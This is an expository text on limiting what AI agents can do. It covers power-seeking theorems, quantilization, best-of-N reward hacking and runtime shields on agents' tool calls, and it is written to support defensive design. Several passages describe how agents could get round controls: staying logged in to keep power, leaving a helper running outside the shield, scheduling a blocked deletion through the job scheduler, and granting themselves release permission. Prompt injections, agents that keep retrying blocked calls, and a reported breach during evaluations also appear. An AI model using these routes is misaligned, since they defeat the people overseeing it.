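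Armstrong's argument matters less for an agent behind a shield, because leakage is already calculated on the assumption that the agent maximises its second goal. A satisficer that becomes a maximiser therefore can't exceed the computed leakage, as long as its actions still go through the shield. The danger is that a permitted action might create something that acts outside the shield. One of Armstrong's readers worried that a satisficer might build a resource-gathering helper and leave it running after the target has been met. If the permitted set includes starting a new program with its own network access, the model has to include what that program can do, or the computed leakage will be far too low.

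### Why different goals can favour the same actions

A designer usually doesn't know which second goal an agent might have. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count goals so that they don't have to guess which one it is. They describe a decision-maker with a function $p(X \mid \theta)$, the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter could be a goal, a reward function or some other setting.

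A decision-maker with a parameter $\theta$ is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if rearranging $\theta$ can turn a preference for $A$ into a preference for $B$. In one example, $\theta$ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker picks $A$ if the number is 1 and $B$ otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from $A$ to $B$. A decision-maker that picks $A$ whatever the number is can't be retargeted.

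The theorem applies when there are $n$ rearrangements that each turn every parameter favouring $A$ into one favouring $B$, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter. Every parameter that favours $A$ then has $n$ counterparts that favour $B$, and no counterpart appears twice, so at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the example with six numbers, $n$ is 5.

Suppose the agent has finished with the records and its permitted set contains two actions. It can log out, which leads to one final outcome, or stay logged in, from where it can reach any of three others. Its goal could rank the four outcomes in 24 ways. The best outcome requires logging out in six of these rankings and staying logged in in the other 18. Staying logged in is therefore the better choice under three times as many rankings, although none of them was chosen with access in mind.

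Satisficing does not remove the tendency. If the agent picks at random between the two highest-ranked outcomes, it logs out half the time under 12 of the rankings and never under the other 12, so no ranking makes it more likely to log out than to stay. The newer theorem's main advance over earlier results is that it covers decision rules from optimal to random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that the earlier theorems dealt with optimal agents in fully observable environments, and that real agents will have neither perfect policies nor perfect information. The thesis also applies the newer theorem to agents learning to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

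In the theorem, "most" means most parameters, counted without regard to how likely each one is. If training nearly always produces one of the six rankings that favour logging out, the other 18 hardly matter. The theorem also requires the decision to depend on the parameter in the right way. An agent that logs out because every employee in its training data did so is closer to the stubborn decision-maker. The outcomes must also be comparable. If staying logged in gave access only to outcomes that rank low under nearly all goals, the count would be different.

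One reply to the point about training is that useful training methods tend to be retargetable, because developers value methods they can aim at many different tasks. Turner's thesis therefore warns that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. This is a reason for concern about training methods in general, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular agent will seek power.

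A designer of permitted sets can use the theorem to help choose which leakages to compute first. Even without a list of the agent's possible goals, the designer can let $g$ give a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent still holds its credentials after the job is done. If the permitted set forces the agent to log out, that leakage is zero, and the agent can't pursue any goal that depends on continued access.

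### Drawing the action from trusted behaviour

Another option is to take the choice away from the agent and draw the action at random. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a way of doing this that she called quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a distribution over actions that people trust, for example how often a human would take each one. A quantilizer works as follows:

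1. Rank the actions by expected utility $U$.
2. Keep the highest-ranked ones until they make up a share $q$ of the trusted distribution $D$.
3. Draw one of these at random, in the proportions that $D$ gives them.

At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates $D$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability under $D$.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes the method work. The quantilizer takes no action with more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability, $Q_q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm an action does, then

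$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, because the inequality holds for every non-negative $c$.

Suppose an employee who processes batches of records exports the entire database once in every 10,000 batches, causing \$1 million in damage. The expected damage is \$100 per batch. Suppose also that exporting scores highest on speed, which is all the utility function measures.

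| Who handles the batch | Probability of exporting | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 1 in 10,000 | \$100 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 1 in 1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 1 in 100 | \$10,000 |
| Maximiser | 1 | \$1,000,000 |

The protection comes from the random draw, not the set. If the designer gave an agent the same top tenth of actions as its permitted set, the agent could export the database every time.

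Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility for a given limit on risk, where the limit is that no action may have more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability. Carey contrasts this with methods that maximise a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour. Those methods tend to settle on one fixed action, and if that action causes hidden harm, they cause it every time.

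MIRI argues that quantilization also escapes Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times as likely to build one as an agent that samples from the trusted distribution. If people would hand the job to an uncontrolled maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000.

### One draw or many

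The bound applies to a single draw, but most agents act many times. If a harmful plan needs ten particular actions in a row and an employee takes each with probability 0.1, the employee carries out the plan once in 10 billion runs. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that draws at every step carries it out every time if each of the ten actions has the highest utility at its step, because that action then makes up the whole top tenth. After $n$ draws, the bound is $1/q^n$ times the trusted probability. Each action looks ordinary on its own, which is also the problem with harmful sequences of individually permitted tool calls.

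Drawing a whole plan at once keeps the bound. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-step plans carries out the harmful one at most once in a billion runs. But it gains much less. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the employee works fast on a random half of them. The fastest tenth of whole jobs has about 59 fast steps on average, and the fastest hundredth has about 63. Drawing a separate action at each step would have made all 100 steps fast. MIRI accepts that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

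Drawing at every step does work for some harms. If damage adds up and no step affects the next, ten times the trusted policy's damage at each step adds up to ten times its total damage. In the copied-records example, if an employee copies one record in 1,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ copies at most one in 100. That is at most one record on average over the whole job, compared with 100 for an agent that chooses for itself. When actions do affect later states, the designer could limit how often the agent reaches each state over the whole run, relative to the trusted policy. This restores the bound for harms that depend on a single state. To cover harmful sequences, the state would have to record the sequence.

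### What the trusted distribution has to be like

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Carey shows that it can fail if there are hidden benefits too. Suppose an employee uses two methods equally often, and one has a hidden benefit of 100 while the other has a hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects cancel out on average, so the employee's behaviour looks harmless. If the harmful method scores slightly higher on the visible utility, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ uses it every time and loses 100. If hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between.

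In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers which case is realistic. He thinks the effects of a fully general, autonomous task can be very good or very bad, which leaves only imitation. Taylor's assumption may hold for some narrower tasks, but Carey leaves that question to experiments.

A poor choice of distribution can also make the draw useless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) discusses an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. If the observed reward is very high in one faulty state, many policies can collect it, and a random draw from the best policies only selects a different route to that state. The paper proposes finding policies that get their reward from separate groups of states and drawing among those, since it is much less likely that all the states in several groups are faulty.

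For language models, the natural trusted distribution is the model's own output. Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), doubts that this gains much. He argues that quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful, and that it takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. A designer who wants at most one disaster in 10,000 draws at $q = 0.01$ must trust the underlying model to cause at most one in a million draws, and checking that would take millions of samples.

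### How random choice has performed

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. A car had to leave a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the usual points but was not supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. People supplied the demonstrations, which ranged from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts with the robot.

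Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the designer's measure. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Of the three tasks, Taylor's guarantee applies only to pinball. The quantilizers only approximated the method the theorem describes, because they had to learn the top demonstrations from limited data.

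Best-of-$N$ sampling, a close relative of quantilization, is already common. A model generates $N$ candidates, and the one with the highest score is chosen. An output appears among the $N$ with at most $N$ times its original probability, so quantilization's harm bound applies with $N$ in place of $1/q$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses how true quality changes as selection gets stronger when the score is imperfect. Under its assumptions, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once. A rise followed by a fall is the worrying case, because the score keeps improving after true quality starts to fall.

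*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that control robots. As $N$ grows, the highest-scoring candidate is more often one whose score is too high. At $N = 75$, the researchers tried a softer rule that spreads the probability over several high-scoring candidates. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Some settings of the softer rule raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft rule lost most of the gain.

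## Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which can be a message to a person or a tool call. A tool call names a program and supplies its arguments, such as "refund $40 on order 1042". Designers define the permitted set by writing conditions, and a shield tests each proposed call against them. They can't define the set by ranking actions, because no table gives the value of every call an agent might write.

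### A permitted set written as conditions

Suppose an agent proposes tool $t$ with arguments $x$ on behalf of user $u$, and $h$ is the history of everything it has done so far. With conditions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$, the permitted set is

$$C(h,u) = \{(t,x) : \varphi_i(t,x,u,h) \text{ holds for every } i\}$$

For an agent that handles refunds in an online shop, the conditions might be:

- *Tool*: the agent may look up orders and issue refunds, but not delete customer accounts.
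- *Arguments*: the refund is no more than the price of the order.
- *Authority*: the order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
- *History*: the agent has not already refunded this order.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) describes two systems that enforce rules on agents' tool calls, Progent and AgentSpec. Progent applies rules to tool names and arguments, and its permissions can only narrow during a run. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition to test and a way of enforcing the result.

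Several sets of rules often apply to an agent at once, from the company, the team and the user. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combine them by keeping only the tools that every set allows and taking the smallest budget. If any set requires human approval, so does the combination. They prove that the combination is at least as strict as each set and no stricter than that requires.

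When one agent hands work to another, the second agent may use only the permissions they share and the smaller of their budgets. If the first may search, refund and email with a budget of $100, and the second may search, refund and delete with a budget of $500, the second may only search and refund for that work, with a budget of $100. This prevents an agent from gaining permissions by delegating. It can also leave the second agent with no tools, so the designer must ensure it can at least report back.

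### One refund per order

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of an agent that may issue only one refund per order, for no more than the original price. Brooker argues that such a rule limits refunds whatever the agent has read, including prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will process.

Let $O$ be the orders the agent can refund, $p_o$ the price of order $o$ and $r_o$ the total it refunds on that order. The rule guarantees

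$$\sum_{o \in O} r_o \le \sum_{o \in O} p_o$$

Suppose a customer has three orders, worth $20, $35 and $45, and the agent makes 100 calls in whole dollars.

| Rule | Most the agent can pay out |
|---|---|
| Each refund is below $500 | $49,900 |
| Each refund is at most the price | $4,500 |
| One refund per order | Three refunds of any size |
| One refund per order, at most the price | $100 |
| All refunds on an order together are at most its price | $100 |

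Both halves of Brooker's rule are needed for a useful bound. The sample policy in his post works like the first row of the table, because it permits any refund below $500 to a user with the right tag, regardless of the price or earlier refunds. It illustrates the policy language, but a shop that copied it would have no limit on its total loss.

The limit on the running total (last row) has the same bound as "one refund per order" (fourth row) but blocks fewer calls. If a customer returns two items from one order a week apart, the limit permits both refunds, while "one refund per order" forbids the second.

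The bound also depends on details outside the rule. The price must come from the shop's own records, because the agent could supply a false one. The shield must check and record each refund in a single step, or two simultaneous calls could both pass before either refund is recorded.

The set $O$ matters most. If the agent can refund any of 10,000 orders with an average price of $40, the bound on total refunds is $400,000, and it rises with every new order, including those an accomplice places. Outsiders can't raise a daily limit of $2,000, but once the agent reaches it, honest customers have to wait until the next day for their refunds.

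The bound limits leakage, in the previous section's sense, for the single goal of paying out money. It does not limit other harms, such as refusing every legitimate refund or sending one customer's address to another customer.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

In the address example, the agent reads one customer's record and then sends a message to another customer. It needs both tools for its work, so a rule that applies to each call separately has to forbid a tool the agent needs or permit the leak. A rule that also depends on earlier calls can permit both tools and forbid only a message to one customer after the agent has read another's record.

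*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives a military example with four calls. An agent that plans medical evacuations requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight. It changes the cargo list, where the category still reads "cargo" but the description mentions ammunition. Then it sends the aircraft across the line. Carrying ammunition under a medical marking misuses a protected emblem, but no single call reveals the misuse.

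Their shield therefore combines three checks. The first covers places, such as where an aircraft flies or which computers a record can reach. The second covers the order and timing of events, and the third covers the content of the text. The shield applies each call to a copy of its model of the world, runs the checks, and carries out the call only if they pass.

Kekatos and colleagues compared this shield with a guard that checked each call separately, using nine attacks and nine harmless sequences. The single-call guard let six attacks succeed and interfered with three harmless sequences. It refused every release of a casualty record because it could not check whether a commander had authorised it earlier. With all three checks, no attack succeeded and no harmless sequence was affected.

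Nine attacks are too few to establish how often the shield misses an attack, since one that misses up to 30% could plausibly stop all nine. The researchers also generated 400 random variations in each of two military settings, and the shield again made no errors. However, they designed both the attacks and the rules. They also wrote the single-call guard, in the style of AgentSpec, so its result doesn't measure AgentSpec itself. The text check looks for a fixed list of words, so an attacker can get past it by describing the ammunition differently.

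The random variations exposed a case of over-blocking. Two parts of the program looked up the same authorisation under different names, so an early version refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel. The hand-written tests had missed this because none of them included an authorised request to open one.

### Labels that follow the data

A rule that forbids an agent from sending messages after it reads a record is simple when the agent has one tool for reading records and another for sending messages. The rule is harder to apply when the agent has a command line, because it can copy the record to a temporary file, rename it, merge it with another file and upload the result. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) handles this by attaching a label to every file and updating the labels as data moves.

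In their example, a company's inventory is sensitive, a status report is public, and the agent may upload only public files:

| Command | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and change the label to sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based on the command alone could allow one and deny the other. Every copy gets the label of its source, so the same rule works however many temporary files the agent uses in between.

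Tether also keeps a label $\mathcal{T}$ for the agent's context, which is the text the model has in front of it. Writing $\sigma(r)$ for the label of file $r$ and $\sqcup$ for the stricter of two labels, the update when the agent reads a file is

$$\mathcal{T} \leftarrow \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r)$$

Anything the agent then writes from its context receives at least this label.

The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, since one line can start a script that opens files and network connections. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the requests the command makes to the operating system and holds back outgoing network traffic. If everything the command did complies with the rules, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

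These records don't show exactly which data went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, so it tends to block more than necessary.

The label on the context can do the same, because it never becomes less strict during a run. One of the paper's sample policies permits uploads to outside sites only if both the file and the context are public. Under that policy, an agent that displays a single line of the inventory can't upload even a public file to an outside site for the rest of the run. A designer could let a person lower a label after checking the content. Sistla and colleagues mentioned this option but left it out because their policy did not need it.

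In tests on two sets of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The tests included 344 runs in which the agent attempted something harmful and 1,590 harmless ones. The scope excludes runs that use services Tether can't trace, such as databases, though a policy can block access to these altogether. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as when an agent puts a subtle flaw into a program it was asked to edit.

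The rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a designer can prove, for example, that a policy never allows an agent to read a secret file. Such a proof assumes that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. Sistla and colleagues test this assumption by running randomly generated commands whose effects they know in advance.

### Advice along with the refusal

An agent that is told only that a call is forbidden may propose it repeatedly. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in experiments and introduces a shield that also suggests what to do next. A language model translates a manual written for employees into the shield's formal rules once, before any agent runs.

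MENTOR's example is a manual for booking business trips. Employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly distances of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. MENTOR treats the rules about the order of steps as a game between the agent and its environment, as classical shields do. It works out which tools, at each point in the process, would make it impossible to finish within the rules and which would bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the tools' arguments and can propose a permitted value, such as economy instead of business class.

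If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and supplies the text of the rule about distances and the call that checks the distance. It also prevents the agent from stopping before it has made a booking, until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls. Shields that only forbid actions do not prevent an agent from waiting forever.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with Progent, AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call. The table shows results for Gemma 4, an open model, in two of the settings. Each figure is the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts. The standard errors are five to seven percentage points.

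| Guard | Company operations | Online retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | 72% | 40% |
| MENTOR, masking as well | 57% | 25% |

In retail, none of the three rival guards produced clearly different results from using no guard. Anand and colleagues attribute this largely to missing guidance, since the agents kept repeating blocked calls. But they ran the rival guards themselves and wrote AgentSpec's rules with their own translation method, so the guards' developers might have got better results. The tasks also measure whether an agent follows a manual, while Progent is a security system. Toyoda and colleagues cite a published test in which Progent withstood attackers' attempts to get around it, but the test used only one attack template.

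A score of 40% is less bad than it looks, because the agent passes a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded in 83% of attempts would score about 40%.

The last row of the table refers to a form of masking. A model writes a tool name piece by piece, and this version of MENTOR gives zero probability to pieces that could lead only to forbidden tools and raises the probability of pieces that lead to recommended ones. This version did worse than advice alone for Gemma 4, but it helped Llama 3.1, which sometimes failed to act on written advice and whose scores rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

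MENTOR still depends on language models to translate the manual and to convert the task description and some tool outputs into facts that the rules can use. A language model also writes the test cases that check the translation, so passing them doesn't prove that the translation matches the manual. Compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation.

### When the system is already breaking the rules

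The rules so far assume that the agent starts in an acceptable state. Suppose several lines in a power grid are overloaded and the operator needs a few steps to relieve them. A rule that permits only actions that leave no line overloaded would forbid every first step. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied which rule lets a language-model agent recover without making anything worse.

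SiLR simulates each proposed action before carrying it out. It permits the action if it overloads no additional power lines and increases no existing overload by more than 5%. Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on a simulated power grid, first in detail on three scenarios, then on all 24.

| An action is permitted if | Recovered, 3 scenarios | Recovered, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
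| No overload remains | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload grows by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| Both of SiLR's conditions hold | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise a comparison of 21 recoveries against 9, but that comes from the three scenarios. On the full set, the rule based on the total recovered 80% of the time, so it still did worse, but by much less.

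The total overload is a poor guide because it can fall while one line gets much worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total drops from 20 to 19.1, but the first line may now fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can replace their rule, because any score has to rank every pair of states, including pairs in which each state is worse than the other in some respect.

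The 5% allowance applies to each step and compounds, so an overload could grow by nearly 48% over the eight steps of an episode with every step permitted. SiLR also requires a simulator that accurately predicts the effect of each action. Power companies already use such simulators, but a shop has no such simulator of its customers.

### Maximally permissive, relative to the rules

Tripathi and colleagues prove a theorem that could sound like a guarantee against over-blocking. They define the permitted set as

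$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adm}} = \{a : a \text{ satisfies every condition and } \text{Risk}(a) \le \rho\}$$

where $\rho$ is a ceiling on estimated risk. According to the theorem, every action in the set satisfies the conditions, and every action that satisfies them and stays under the ceiling is in the set. The gate that enforces the set is therefore "maximally permissive".

The proof restates the definition. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the theorem doesn't show the policy to be complete. For the refund agent, a gate whose only rule is "below $500" and a gate that forbids all refunds are both maximally permissive in this sense. The theorem rules out a gate that blocks more than its rules require, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good. Classical shields are permissive in a stronger sense, because their permissiveness is defined relative to a specified harm rather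 than a list of conditions.

The theorem also takes the facts about each call as given. Let $c$ be the true situation and $\hat c$ the description the gate receives. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action allowed}) \le \Pr(\hat c \ne c) + \Pr(\text{unsafe action allowed} \mid \hat c = c)$$

Correct logic in the gate reduces only the second term. For example, a gate that correctly forbids sending confidential files will still let one through if somebody has labelled it "public".

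The first term was the larger problem in Tripathi and colleagues' own test, where the gate let through 44 of 842 actions that broke a rule. They trace these errors to wrong or missing facts, such as mislabelled documents and outdated descriptions of services. The gate did worst on attempts to escape from a restricted environment, missing 9 of 43 because its classification of commands was incomplete.

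### What the rules cost

In the same test, Tripathi and colleagues, most of whom work at Volkswagen Digital Services, compared their gate with a simpler one that checked the user's role and a list of allowed tools. Their gate intervened in 94.8% of the forbidden actions, compared with 67.1% for the simpler gate. It also interrupted 4.2% of the 1,094 acceptable actions, compared with 2.1%, and the share of tasks completed was lower, at 86.9% rather than 90.7%.

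Of the 798 forbidden actions the gate caught, it blocked 619, sent 121 to a person for approval and redirected 58 towards saving the work before the budget ran out. Sending an action for approval prevents harm only if the person rejects it.

A per-action error rate of 4.2% also matters more in long tasks. If errors were independent, an agent that made 20 acceptable calls would have a 58% chance of at least one needless interruption.

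Kekatos and colleagues tested their shield in an experiment published in October 2026. They ran Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, for 12 episodes in each of four conditions, with and without an injected instruction and with and without the shield. With the injected instruction, the agent reached a forbidden state in six episodes when unshielded and in none when shielded, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01 on Fisher's exact test). Without the injected instruction, it reached a forbidden state in one unshielded episode and in no shielded ones.

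The shield blocked an average of 2.4 calls per attacked episode and 4.6 per benign one. These averages are rough because each condition had only 12 episodes, and a small model that keeps retrying a forbidden call can inflate them. A blocked call also doesn't mean that the task failed, because the agent could try another way.

A larger experiment by the same group measured task completion over 400 episodes, using a scripted planner that chose the fastest evacuation without knowing the rules on sharing records. Without the shield, the planner always delivered the casualty's record but broke the rules in 77% of episodes. With the shield, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85% of episodes. In the 60 episodes it abandoned, no facility within reach could lawfully receive the record. In most of the episodes where it delivered the record, the planner used the shield's reason for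 refusing a call to find a permitted route, usually with two extra calls.

### Actions that never reach the check

A rule can constrain only those actions that pass through the program that enforces it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements for controlling them, including one with no control at all. The arrangements fall into three main groups:

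| Where the control sits | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls sent through the gateway | Tools running on the agent's own machine, files changed directly |
| Inside the agent's software | Calls that the software dispatches | Programs that keep running after the call ends |
| In the core of the operating system | Nearly all file, program and network activity | Actions that stay within the agent's own memory |

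Five of the 15 paths, including scheduled jobs, bypass every control above the operating system. If a gateway blocks the disk agent from deleting backups but lets it add jobs to the computer's scheduler, the agent can schedule the deletion for later, and the gateway never receives a deletion request.

A control in the operating system catches more actions than a gateway does but has less information about each one. A gateway receives the details of a call, such as a $40 refund on order 1042, whereas the operating system records only that some program sent data over the network. A designer who wants to enforce rules about the details of calls and also rules about actions that bypass the gateway needs both controls. Another option, which Brooker recommends, is to run the agent in an isolated environment where the gateway is the only way out.

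Toyoda and colleagues confirmed their predictions by running real agents and comparing each control's records with the operating system's own. These runs covered only 4 of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis.

Kekatos and colleagues found similar gaps in their own shield. For three of the five tools that could put a record somewhere, the shield did not check the destination, so an agent could copy a casualty record straight to a forbidden computer. The agent could also call the tool that grants permission to release records, and used it to authorise itself. They fixed the first problem by checking every tool that can have the forbidden effect, and the second by recording who grants each permission and ignoring any that the agent grants itself.

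In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The evaluation environments allowed the models to do more than the designers had intended.
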